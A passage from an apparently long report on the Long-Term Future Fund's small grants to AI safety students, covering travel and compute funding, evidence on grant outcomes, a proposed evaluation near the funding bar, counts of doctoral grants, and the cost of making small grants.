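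The managers didn't think every cheap trip was worth funding. Their 2023 list of borderline cases included a $2,000 conference visit. A trip to present a finished paper changes little about the research, and the student's department or supervisor may pay for it. A visit like Chan's can change what the student works on and who writes their references, so a funder has more reason to pay for it.

Applicants can also ask for travel money publicly on Manifund, where Dhruvin Patel requested a top-up to attend a workshop in Oxford on biosecurity and AI safety. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund* page, which groups projects by theme, lists the request as unfunded, with $0 raised. A donor has little reason to spend time investigating a stranger's travel costs, and a workshop has a fixed date. The LTFF had to give every applicant an answer, though it sometimes did so late.

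### One grant to a laboratory

The LTFF's $200,000 grant to Krueger's new group at Cambridge was partly for computing. According to EA Funds, the lab he was joining had about two GPUs per student, spread across small servers and workstations. None of them was state of the art, according to AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger*. Academics in the 2024 survey typically had access to twice as many GPUs. A student at the lab told Adam Gleave that the shortage limited which experiments they could attempt and wasted their time.

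Krueger's grant was 133 times the size of Clymer's. If Krueger had spent all of it on renting GPUs at $2 an hour, it would have bought 100,000 hours, enough to keep eleven running all year. If a GPU costs $15,000 to buy, the same money would rent one for 7,500 hours, or ten months of continuous use, leaving aside electricity and repairs. A group can therefore do better by buying, since several students taking turns can keep a GPU busy for ten months, which one student seldom does.

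A grant to a laboratory also reaches students who would never have heard of the LTFF, and they can start an experiment without waiting a month for an answer. The supervisor can see better than a part-time fund manager which student needs more compute this week. But the money helps only the supervisor's own students. A student in a department where nobody works on AI safety is more likely to lack a sympathetic supervisor and still has to apply alone.

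### Credits and office space

Since the LTFF's early years, companies and other funders have begun to offer more help in kind. In August 2026, the American AI developer Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The company runs a service called Tinker for fine-tuning such models, in which the student writes the training code and the company supplies the GPUs.

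The company's suggested topics include whether fine-tuning can make a model better at defending computer systems without making it equally good at attacking them, whether safety training survives deliberate attempts to remove it, and why training a model on a narrow, harmful task sometimes makes it behave badly in general. The company welcomes other ideas, and a project like Clymer's, which trained models on one kind of task and tested them on others, would fit well. The maximum is 33 times his grant.

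The Foresight Institute offers money, office space and compute together. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000, and a deadline of 31 October 2026. The institute gives priority to projects that use AI as their main tool. It also strongly prefers people who will work at one of the hubs, at least for short periods, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. This could suit a student who lives in Berlin or is between degrees and can move, but it is less useful to a student in Edinburgh with a supervisor and a teaching timetable. The review takes about three months, so someone who applies at the deadline would hear at the end of January, around when papers are due for one of the year's largest machine learning conferences.

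Cloud companies give credits too. Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026* (2026), a guide for applicants, lists up to $5,000 from Amazon for students and $1,000 from Google for PhD students. Both programmes take applications all year, and Amazon's credits expire after a year. AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have also run schemes giving outside researchers free use of their models, which helps students study the systems that the public uses.

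### What credits can't buy

A dollar of credit is often worth less than a dollar in cash. If a large cloud company charges $4 an hour for a GPU that a smaller one rents for $2, then $5,000 in the large company's credits buys 1,250 hours, which would cost $2,500 in cash at the smaller one. Credits also won't pay for Kirk's raters, Lopez-Wild's computer or Chan's rent in Cambridge. A student with $50,000 in credits and no money for living costs over the summer may have to take an internship and leave the credits unused.

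Some research can't be done with credits for a company's private model. Students usually can't see the model's internal calculations, so the credits are of little use for interpretability. The company may also change or withdraw the model halfway through a project, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. A student who wants to find out how easily a model can learn something dangerous needs explicit permission, because the work involves producing output that companies' usage policies normally forbid.

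A developer that provides credits chooses which projects to support and may learn what a student is working on before anyone else does. It can influence research even without punishing critical work, because a student who expects to need more credits next year may choose a topic the developer is less likely to object to. Readers may also doubt favourable results even when the student was fair. Thinking Machines Lab releases its own open-weight models, so it has an interest in evidence that such models can be made safe. It also has good reason to want the problems found, and its published list of topics includes ways in which open-weight models could go wrong.

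Open-weight models reduce the problem because a student can publish their code and data, and another group can repeat the work on different machines. Repeating it usually costs much less than the original project. In the eight-billion-parameter example, repeating 15 of the 150 runs on rented GPUs would take 75 hours and cost $150. A small cash reserve would let a student check the most important results without the company's help.

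## What the grants achieved

To judge whether a student grant was worthwhile, a funder needs to know whether the student did what they proposed, whether the work mattered, and whether they would have done it anyway. The LTFF published what some grantees did and its managers' opinions of how much the work mattered. It had much less evidence about what the grantees would have done without the money.

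### What grantees did

Gabriel Mukobi, the Stanford graduate whose master's the managers had compared with a MATS extension, received $40,680 towards nine months of the degree. He told the fund that the money let him spend time on coursework and research instead of part-time jobs. Zhang and colleagues report that he produced several publications, which got favourable media coverage, and was accepted by four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. He finished in March 2024 instead of June, so he didn't need the whole grant.

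Mukobi clearly did what he had proposed, but it is harder to say how much of it the grant caused. He already had a perfect grade average as an undergraduate, had taken six graduate-level courses and had started Stanford's AI alignment group, so he would probably have won a PhD place even with a part-time job. The grant's clearest benefit was the time he would otherwise have spent working, and perhaps the three months.

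Some grantees finished only part of what they had planned. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn research they had already posted online into academic papers. The research was about steering a language model by changing its internal activity while it runs. They released two preprints, but as far as Zhang knew, no journal or conference had accepted either one when the fund reported on the grant. The managers had wanted academic reviewers to criticise the work, which releasing a preprint doesn't guarantee.

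Other grantees changed plans. David Reber, for example, left Michael Cohen's project, and the LTFF paid James Bernardi to take over. Reber's grant was small, so the fund lost little.

Joe Collman's third grant is harder to judge, because he kept working but wrote little down. He had found a new problem in debate and proposed splitting one of the debaters into separate agents, one of which would lack some of the information. According to Bergal and colleagues, Adam Gleave thought the idea promising but could not assess it fully without a detailed write-up. He also thought debate had more pressing problems than the one Collman had found. Gleave renewed the grant based largely on an interview.

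### Whether the work mattered

The LTFF paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith and several colleagues used sparse autoencoders, a technique that separates a neural network's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. Linch Zhang, who is not an expert on the subject, thought this research and similar work at Anthropic were among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023.

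A senior AI safety researcher who read a draft of that assessment strongly disagreed. The two groups published around the same time, and the researcher thought only Anthropic's evidence was strong enough to justify further work by others. Zhang found this argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing. If it is right, the field would have learned about the technique at almost the same time without the grants. The grants could still have been worthwhile for training people, since Zhang believed Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported.

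The LTFF kept funding Alexander Turner despite Oliver Habryka's doubts about his research. After three grants of $30,000 between 2019 and 2021, it gave him $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In 2023 it approved $220,000 for a year of full-time research and separately granted $115,411 to a team he led. Habryka was still not excited about Turner's latest research direction, but he thought these were probably among the best grants the fund had made in recent years.

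Habryka's praise is better evidence than usual because it came from a sceptic. He criticised Turner for presenting his theorems about when AI systems would seek power very formally, and regretted that readers had taken the results to be stronger than they were. Still, Habryka was giving his own opinion of work he had helped to fund. Turner was already a PhD student when he received the first grants, so he would probably have done some of the research without them.

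*Review of past grants*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined a failed grant outside academia. In July 2022 the LTFF gave $100,000 to Lone Pine Games for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Habryka, who had evaluated the application, agreed that the company didn't seem to have done much with the money and called the grant bad in retrospect. A representative of the fund believed the company had put in the hours it promised.

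Commenters also disagreed about whether a finished game would have mattered. An earlier game about an AI that makes paperclips had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it, but another knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it and guessed that the game was worth more than $100,000.

### An outside review of the 2018 and 2019 grants

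In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) reviewed the grants from two early funding rounds, November 2018 and April 2019, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each grantee on Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, mostly without contacting anyone. He then judged whether each grant had achieved its stated purpose or, if the plan had changed, something of similar value.

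| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. Ozzie Gooen, who had the idea for the review, was a guest manager at the LTFF in 2021.

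Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. That share would be 74% if all six grants with very little information had also succeeded. These six averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the rest, so the review has the least information about some of the largest grants. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

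Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, because a public judgement, especially a mistaken one, could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk. One was of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles's nine videos since the grant had averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before it. Sempere put the cost at about seven cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. He said the videos' value depended on whether they produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, which is difficult to measure.

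The review covers only one grant for upskilling, so it offers little evidence about grants for study. Individuals with a research project mostly did well. Grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better, which suggested to Sempere that people first show what they can do for free and get paid for it later. A fund that favored people who had already done similar work would make fewer mistakes, but it would miss students who can't afford to work unpaid.

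His categories also don't distinguish successes by size. A $5,000 grant that delivered a modest workshop could count the same as one that started an important line of research. Commenters pointed out that almost all the value could have come from a single grant without the table showing it.

### What managers and evaluators concluded

When Asya Bergal stepped down as chair in 2023, her best guess was that the fund had done substantial good. She thought accepting applications at any time had let it make good grants that other funders never saw. She singled out several, including grants to MATS, David Krueger, Vanessa Kosoy, Miles and Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. None of those she named was a stipend or top-up for an individual PhD student, though Krueger's laboratory and MATS both train young researchers.

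A manager's view of a grant could change even when the project went well. Bergal and colleagues write that Zhang came to feel very good about the $200,000 for Manifold Markets, then became less sure of its value after FTX's collapse. The company was still doing at least as well as Zhang had expected, but the grant could have done more elsewhere once money was scarce.

In a discussion on LessWrong, several of the managers said they could not give donors strong assurances that the fund had done more good than harm, although Zhang thought the managers who took part were probably more pessimistic than the rest. One risk is that safety research also makes AI more capable or more profitable. The managers had weighed that risk when they funded the work on steering language models.

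Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate more and advises them where to give, reviewed the LTFF in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). It recommended the LTFF as one of its two top-rated funds for reducing catastrophic risks. Its researchers liked the quality of the applicants and the basic selection process, but wanted the managers to record more of their reasoning and reply faster. The review took about ten researcher-days, including planning and correspondence. It dealt mainly with how the fund chose its grants and didn't study what the recipients went on to do.

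The fund's closure has not brought a fuller evaluation. In August 2026 EA Funds called the LTFF "highly impactful" in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, but gave no study of outcomes to support this. In *Closing the LTFF*, Caleb Parikh described the track record as mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement, so a new team could not simply inherit it. Giving What We Can reached a similar conclusion and will not apply its 2023 evaluation to the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of that fund in early 2027, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). The Transformative AI Fund also plans to publish quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, starting before the end of 2026.

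### What would have happened anyway

None of these accounts compares grantees with applicants the fund rejected. This matters because the managers were trying to pick people who would do well. If they succeeded, many grantees would have published papers and found jobs without a grant. Sempere's finding about experienced grantees has the same problem, because those grantees may have made better use of the money or may have needed it less.

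Accounts of the outcomes also come largely from people with an interest in reporting success. Grantees send the fund a progress report every six months, and managers use it when deciding whether to give them more money. A student who hopes for a second grant is therefore likely to describe the first one favourably. Managers were also raising money from donors who read the payout reports.

The published cases are probably not typical either. Zhang and colleagues highlighted seven of the 141 grants they covered and warned that these were probably unrepresentative of the average grant, and certainly of the marginal one. In the same period, recipients of about a quarter of the money asked the fund to withhold their names or leave their grants out of the public report, so outsiders can't look up what those people did next.

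What recipients would have done without the money also depends on the type of grant. Most PhD students would stay in the field without a top-up, as Gleave acknowledged, so counting how many still work on AI safety would reveal almost nothing about the effect of top-ups. The count would be more informative for upskilling grants, since some recipients would otherwise have taken ordinary technology jobs.

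### Comparing applicants on either side of the bar

The LTFF's records would allow a better test. An applicant who scored 2.6 and one who scored 2.4 were probably very similar, but when the bar was 2.5, only the first got the money. A researcher could compare what the two were doing two years later and treat any difference as a rough estimate of what the grant achieved.

The study is feasible because almost all the fund's applications, where applicants gave permission, are now in Lightcone Commons and so survive the closure. The funding bar also changed, which allows a second comparison, between people with the same score who applied at different times. The researcher would also need the managers' scores and the dates the bar changed.

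The number of applicants near the bar is limited. The fund made or approved 486 grants between January 2022 and March 2024. If 28% of them scored within half a point of the bar, as in most of 2022, about 136 grantees were that close. Probably at least as many rejected applicants scored within half a point below it.

Suppose the study asks whether each person is working on AI safety or another of the fund's priorities two years later, and half of the rejected applicants are. With *n* people in each group, the smallest difference that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately:

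smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ *n*)

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone within half a point of the bar | 136 | 17 percentage points |
| The same, if a quarter can't be traced | 102 | 20 percentage points |
| Students and prospective students only, if they are a third | 45 | 30 percentage points |
| Everyone, allowing for the effect of the score itself | 136 | 34 percentage points |

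The last row is the most realistic. People with higher scores should do somewhat better even without a grant, so a careful study would estimate that trend on each side of the bar and measure only the jump at the bar. This takes about four times as many people for the same precision, so with the same number of people, the smallest difference the study could detect doubles.

The study could therefore detect a very large effect across all applicants, but hardly anything about students alone. Benedikt Hoeltgen's grant needed to raise his chance of a funded PhD place by only about eight percentage points. Even without allowing for the trend, detecting a difference that small would take about 610 people in each group, which is more than the total number of grants the fund approved in those 27 months.

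Managers could also have distorted the comparison. A manager who knew where the bar was might have given a favourite 2.6 instead of 2.4. The researcher could first check for this by looking for unusually many scores just above the bar and few just below it.

The November 2022 change avoids this problem, because a manager who gave a score of 2.2 that spring could not have known that the bar would rise to 2.5. At about 20 grants a month, the fund made roughly 200 grants in the ten months before the change, and 28% of them, or about 57, went to people who scored between 2.0 and 2.5. If later applicants were as likely to score in that range, about 110 people missed out on a grant by the end of March 2024. Comparing the two groups could reveal a difference of about 23 percentage points. However, jobs in AI safety and other sources of funding also changed during that time. The researcher could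 correct for some of this by checking how outcomes changed over the same months for people who scored well above the bar.

The July 2023 hold complicates both comparisons, because some applicants above the bar waited for money or may never have received it. Some rejected applicants found another funder. The researcher should keep them in the rejected group, because that funding is part of what would have happened without the LTFF.

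The study would not be expensive. One commenter on the video game grant suggested spending 2% of a fund's budget on an outside evaluator, and estimated that $60,000 would pay a competent person to review about three years of grants from a fund that gives $1 million a year. That is about a third of 1% of the $17.5 million the LTFF paid between January 2022 and March 2024, though the LTFF's larger number of grants would take longer to review. Another commenter proposed emailing grantees a form that quotes their original application and asks how well they met their aims, then checking a random sample of answers. Rejected applicants have less reason to reply, so the researcher would probably have to pay them and look up those who didn't answer. Habryka said if he had more time, better public retrospectives would be among his highest priorities.

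Even a large study of this kind would apply only to grants near the bar. It could show whether the bar was too high or too low, but not what grants to highly rated applicants achieved. Those applicants almost always got the money, so there are hardly any similar people without it to compare them with. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to achieve little and a few large successes to justify the rest, so the study would miss much of the grants' value if those successes came mostly from highly rated applicants.

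## What the grants show about gaps in academic funding

A PhD student may ask a charity for living costs because of a real flaw in how universities pay students, or just because they heard of a fund willing to pay. The LTFF's records contain both kinds of case, and counting the grants is the first step in telling them apart.

### A count of student grants

Bergal and colleagues list 261 grants that the LTFF made between January 2022 and April 2023, with a one-line description of each. A grant counts as doctoral below if its description mentions a PhD, a DPhil (Oxford's name for the degree) or a dissertation that the recipient had already begun. Grants for master's degrees and for people preparing to apply to or start a graduate degree are on separate lines.

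| Purpose | Grants | Total | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD, DPhil or dissertation under way | 16 | $441,275 | $8,900 | $2,305–$139,000 |
| Master's degree | 4 | $69,760 | $19,480 | $800–$30,000 |
| Preparing for a graduate degree | 4 | $33,877 | $7,779 | $1,100–$17,220 |

The 16 doctoral grants made up 3.6% of the $12.16 million that the fund paid out in the period, and all 24 grants together made up 4.5%. The smallest master's grant paid one applicant's $800 admissions fee. The third line includes $9,000 for Matthew MacInnes to spend eight months testing whether AI governance research suited him and preparing an MPhil proposal.

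A few grant descriptions leave it unclear whether the recipient was a student. An anonymous $30,000 "PhD/research stipend" may have gone to someone who wasn't, and without it the doctoral median falls to $8,000. The count leaves out a $5,300 grant to someone moving into AI safety from "mathematics (at PhD level)", who may still have been enrolled.

Four of the doctoral grants account for 74% of the money. One was Daniel Herrmann's teaching buy-out, and another was the $63,259 for a PhD in "Safe and Trusted AI". Ross Graham received $60,000 to finish a dissertation on the public's ethical attitudes to existential risk. The largest grant, $139,000, paid an anonymous student for 25 months of work on a dissertation about what limits the pace of AI research. That is $5,560 a month, well above a doctoral assistant's pay at Maryland, so it may have included tuition.

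Four people received most of the money, and the other twelve doctoral grants averaged about $9,600. A student can't live on that for long in Britain or the United States, so these grants must mostly have supplemented support from somewhere else.

### Students the count leaves out

The count of 16 grants is a minimum, because many students' degrees aren't included in their grant descriptions. The table lists two grants to Josiah Lopez-Wild, but he is identified as a PhD student only in the description of his $8,000 scholarship in January 2023, not in that of his $2,500 computer eight months earlier. Marius Hobbhahn was doing a PhD when he received $30,103, and so was Alan Chan when he visited Cambridge. Adding the computer grant and the grants to Hobbhahn and Chan brings the total to 19 grants and about $486,000, or 4.0% of the money.

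The fund also paid students through organisations. It gave $134,532 to CHERI, a Swiss group working on existential risk, for stipends on its 2022 summer programme, and $60,000 to fund paid AI safety internships for Oxford students. Together these two grants equalled 44% of the total for doctoral grants in the table, though many of the students were probably undergraduates.

Anonymity makes the number of doctoral grants harder to check. Seven of the 16 (44%) are anonymous, compared with 25% of the other grants in the table. With so few grants, the difference could be chance, but students might well prefer that a supervisor or department didn't see the payment. The descriptions of another 62 anonymous grants don't mention a current doctorate. Some look like grants to students, such as $7,500 for a "fall semester stipend" and $45,000 for a project in an academic laboratory, but nobody outside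 the fund can look up the recipients.

The 52 grants that recipients asked the fund not to report averaged about $27,100. If doctoral students were as common among these recipients as in the table, they would have received about three of the grants. If all 52 went to doctoral students, their total would be 68 grants worth $1.85 million, or 15% of the money. The first estimate is probably much closer to the truth, because people who work in government or policy also have good reasons to avoid publicity. Adding the 52 to the table would bring it to 313 grants, still 14 fewer than the 327 the fund paid, and the fund hadn't yet paid some of the grants in the table.

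Someone could repeat the exercise for the fund's whole life using EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which anyone can download. It lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 across four funds, including those for animal welfare and global health. These are grants that the managers recommended, so some may never have been paid, and the short descriptions leave it similarly unclear who was a student.

### How other funders compare

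Trace, a database that Manifund maintains, combines records from EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute, US tax filings and other sources. In 2026 it covered more than 4,500 AI safety grants, worth $2.8 billion, from over 700 funders. Even if every LTFF grant counted as AI safety, the LTFF would account for about 18% of those grants and just over 1% of the money.

Trace is more useful for comparing funders than for counting students. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels, and that it guessed some totals for funders that don't report their donations. A total across funders may also count the same money twice, for example when Open Philanthropy gave money to the LTFF and the LTFF passed it on to a student.

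Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder in the field. The table uses Manifund (2026) for the organisation's two relevant funds, one for work on advanced AI and the other for global catastrophic risks (GCR) more widely.

| Source of grants | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, doctoral grants counted above | 16 | $0.44 million | $28,000 |
| LTFF, all grants, January 2022 – April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,200 |
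| All funders in Trace | 4,500 | $2.8 billion | $620,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI fund, 2025 | 189 | $324.3 million | $1.7 million |
| Coefficient Giving, GCR fund, 2025 | 43 | $85.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Coefficient Giving, AI fund, 2026 so far | 75 | $240.6 million | $3.2 million |

According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's smallest grant is $12,000. Ten of the LTFF's 16 doctoral grants were smaller. Some of Coefficient Giving's larger grants go to universities and fellowships that then pay students, so students receive more of its money than the averages suggest. But a student who needs $8,000 for one term would have to get it through a university or fellowship programme.

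The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, funds a few students generously. Its fellowship covers five years of a PhD, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. At universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, it pays tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for research costs such as travel. The research allowance alone is more than the LTFF's median doctoral grant. Even without tuition, one fellow could cost $250,000 over five years, so all 16 doctoral grants together wouldn't have paid for two fellows.

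### Three other explanations

A grant shows that a student asked for money and that a fund manager thought the work worth funding, but not that the student's university should have paid for it or that nobody else would have.

Another possible explanation for the requests is that students simply wanted more money. The anonymous Oxford student who planned to hire a cleaner already had a stipend, as did Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. Gleave's argument for funding these students would apply equally to a well-paid student whose work was as valuable. A request is better evidence of a gap if it is for a specific cost that existing funders refuse to cover.

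The recipients' locations don't settle whether there is a gap in academic funding. At least four of the nine doctoral grants with a named recipient went to students at Oxford or Imperial College London. British stipends in 2022 were low by American standards, which is consistent with a gap, but Oxford and London are also centres of effective altruism, where students would be more likely to hear about the LTFF.

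The grant may also have replaced money that was already available. Caleb Parikh considered a version of this problem in 2023 when he assessed a $72,827 request from Conjecture, an AI safety company, for a workshop in Japan. He thought organisations with flexible budgets tend to put forward their most fundable projects and, if the grant comes through, spend their own money on something less valuable. He estimated that this and similar concerns made the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, though he didn't consider the figure very reliable.

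The same thing can happen with students. A professor with unrestricted money can ask a funder to support the student working on AI safety and use the unrestricted money for another student. The grant would then look like evidence that universities neglect AI safety, even if the professor had been ready to pay for that student's work. Chad DeChant's case is stronger evidence of a funding gap because his new supervisor had no grant to pay him from.

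The third explanation is that the applicants came largely from one community. Descriptions such as "EA-relevant dissertation" and "areas that intersect economics and EA" suggest that some of the students already used the community's vocabulary. A soil science student with the same shortfall would have had no reason to apply. The grants therefore can't show how common any shortage is, and they make shortages in AI safety look more important relative to those in other subjects.

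The managers also chose applicants for their promise, not their need. They would have turned down a student with no summer income whose thesis they thought unimportant, even though that student had the same funding gap as the students they supported. Applications would be better evidence of these gaps than grants, but the LTFF published only altered descriptions of a few dozen that it considered borderline.

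### The gaps that hold up

Overseas fees are the clearest gap because anyone can confirm from UKRI's published rules that they are not covered, without relying on an applicant's account. Manifund's *Funding researcher on frontier AI governance inclusive of Global Majority* sets out the cost for one student, H, who had a place on a computer science PhD at a leading British university. H needed £33,370 for first-year fees, £24,420 for living costs and about £6,500 for visa costs, or roughly $87,500 in all. H could not take out a British student loan. H was also applying for funding elsewhere but could not count on it arriving in time for an autumn start, so the shortage was partly a matter of timing.

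Writing with colleagues about the LTFF's grant for Kristaps Zilgalvis's biology degree, Asya Bergal said she thought international students generally find it very difficult to get support for degrees in the United States. That is true of undergraduates like Zilgalvis, but much less so of PhD students at American universities, where an assistantship usually covers an overseas student's tuition too.

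There is also a funding gap at the end of a degree, and it is larger in Britain than at many American universities. DeChant and Graham both needed money to finish, and in late 2021 George Green received $11,400, partly for living costs during an extra semester in the United States. But some students take longer because they changed direction or took on too much. Funders can't expect universities to pay for every delay, and deadlines make people finish.

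Summer is a weaker example of a funding gap, because students know about the unfunded months in advance and can often take an internship. In May 2022 the LTFF gave Cindy Wu $5,000 for a summer project on hidden flaws that an attacker could plant in a machine learning model. A technology company would probably have paid her more to work on something else, so the gap was in funding for this kind of research.

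Very few grants in the table are explicitly for a teaching buy-out. Only two of the 261 descriptions mention teaching, Herrmann's and one for $10,800 that helped an anonymous student finish a master's thesis. Students teach in exchange for their pay, so it would be odd to call teaching a funding gap unless the load was heavy enough to delay the degree.

People between degrees aren't enrolled at any university, so no department has a reason to fund them. Some countries have funding schemes for this period, and some people work as research assistants. The resulting shortage of money comes from admissions calendars as much as from budgets. Universities could reduce it at little cost by letting new PhD students start in January, as some already do.

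The gap in funding for small research costs is the easiest to exaggerate, because many supervisors can cover a few thousand dollars. Grants for work that a normal research budget doesn't anticipate are more convincing evidence of a gap. In June 2022, an anonymous applicant received $26,000 for software engineering to revise and resubmit a paper on reinforcement learning. Reviewers often ask for new experiments after the project's money has run out. Compute can also cost far more than a supervisor can pay.

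### Subjects without a department

Ten of the 16 doctoral grants were for work connected with AI, two for biosecurity, one for research on attitudes to existential risk and one for economics. The other two have no stated subject. A department had already admitted every recipient who was enrolled, so universities can't have been entirely closed to their subjects. The harder problem was paying for the work after admission. A student whose stipend comes from teaching, or from a grant that the supervisor won for another purpose, can study an unusual topic only in addition to the paid work.

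The Future of Life Institute seems to see the same problem. According to Oregon State University's description, the institute's fellowship is also open to existing PhD students who would not otherwise have funding to work on AI existential safety. This is good evidence because the institute is a separate funder, but it cares about the same risks as the LTFF and may have noticed the same applicants.

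There is also evidence against the idea. The title of the $63,259 grant, "Safe and Trusted AI", is also the name of a doctoral training centre that UKRI funds at King's College London and Imperial. If the student was there, the subject already had British public funding, and the problem was more likely the student's fees or the size of the stipend. Interpretability has become an ordinary topic in machine learning since 2022.

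The gap looks likely to last longer in philosophy. Herrmann's topic, embedded agency, lies between philosophy, decision theory and computer science, and a reviewer from any one of them might think it belonged to another. Established scholars also turned to the LTFF. In 2022 Steve Petersen received about $20,800 to work on the idea of agency, and Derek Shiller received $11,000 for a project on whether computers could be conscious. Neither sum would pay for much of a professor's time, but philosophers have few other sources of grants this size. Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, which funds most public doctoral studentships in philosophy, is cutting the number it supports each year from 425 to 300 by 2029–30.

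### Public funding in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation offered 1,000 Graduate Research Fellowships, about half as many as the year before, and in June it offered another 500. Each fellowship pays the student $37,000 a year for three years and gives the university $16,000 a year towards tuition and fees, a total of $159,000. With about 500 fewer fellowships, the 2025 intake was offered roughly $80 million less than the 2024 intake, a difference more than twice what the LTFF paid out in its whole existence.

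The White House then proposed cutting the foundation's budget for 2026 by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut, but universities had to decide how many students to admit before they knew it would. Several had already reduced their intake. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences cut PhD places in its science division by more than three-quarters for two years. Two causes were the loss of federal grants during a dispute with the government and a higher tax on large endowments.

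In Britain, the pressure comes partly from more generous stipends. After the latest rise in UKRI's minimum stipend and home fee, a training budget that stayed the same in cash would support about 4.6% fewer students. Higher pay means that students who get a place have less need for a top-up, but it leaves more people without a place.

These cuts came too late to explain the grants that the LTFF made in 2022, but they change which gap matters most. The typical LTFF grant to a PhD student depended on somebody else paying the stipend, and $8,900 doesn't help a student whose university has withdrawn their place. If places stay scarce, more good applicants will miss out on a PhD for reasons unrelated to ability. This would weaken Gleave's worry about adverse selection, because a funder could infer less about an applicant from a rejection. It would also make whole-degree grants easier to justify,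 though at $250,000 each a small fund could afford only a few.

The effect will vary by subject. The White House's 2026 budget proposal kept spending on AI roughly level while cutting most other fields, and technology companies still pay AI students well for internships. Biology has been hit harder. In March 2025 the US health department cancelled grants for research on antiviral drugs for future pandemics because the COVID-19 emergency had ended. In 2022 the LTFF gave Noga Aharony $20,000 to support a PhD on using computers to detect new pathogens. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the LTFF's successor will for now support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI, so a student with Aharony's interests may find both public and private money scarcer.

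## What small grants cost to make, and who makes them now

The median LTFF grant to a doctoral student in 2022–23 was $8,900. Few other funders will consider a request that small, largely because a grant of $5,000 takes nearly as much work to make as one of $500,000. Paying a person directly also brings legal complications, and a university that handles the money may add more than 50% to the cost.

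### The work behind each grant

For any grant, someone has to read the application, talk to referees, check the budget, sign an agreement, send the money and read the progress report. The funder also pays for staff time spent on rejected applications.

The LTFF's figures allow a rough estimate of what a grant costs to make. The fund had nine managers in mid-2023, who generally worked three to ten hours a week each. If that held from May 2023 to March 2024, they worked between 1,300 and 4,300 hours in a period when the fund paid 141 grants. That is about 9 to 30 hours per grant, including the time spent on rejections. At 20 hours and $75 an hour, a grant cost $1,500 to make, or 4% of the fund's average grant of $38,000. The same $1,500 would be 30% of a $5,000 grant and 0.3% of a $500,000 one. The larger grant deserves more investigation, but not a hundred times as much. The estimate leaves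 out the staff who handled contracts and payments.

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that houses EA Funds, gave out £500,000 through a scheme called EA Grants. Its staff had spent about 740 hours on the scheme and expected to spend another 100. CEA calculated that this came to £600 given away per hour, compared with an estimated £20,000 at Open Philanthropy. It warned that such a comparison has limitations. One is that it doesn't measure the good done per pound, which may be higher for small grants than for large ones.

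The cost of making each grant still matters to funders with a lot of money and few staff. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants worldwide, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 people directed $300 million a year, each would be responsible for about $6.7 million, and would have to make about 13 grants a week to give it away in grants of $10,000.

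Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a shortage of grantmakers had held back his team's work for a year or two. But he said that when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. More staff might therefore not have led to many more large grants. Still, a team that can't keep up with large requests has little reason to prioritize small ones.

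The Alignment Project, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is meant for academic research, but its grants are usually between £50,000 and £1 million. According to UK AISI, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees. The project has £27 million, or £450,000 per grantee if the first round used all of it. The £50,000 minimum is roughly $65,000, more than 15 of the 16 doctoral grants the LTFF made in 2022–23. A student can benefit when a supervisor wins one of these grants, but can't apply to the project for a summer's living costs.

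### Paying a person

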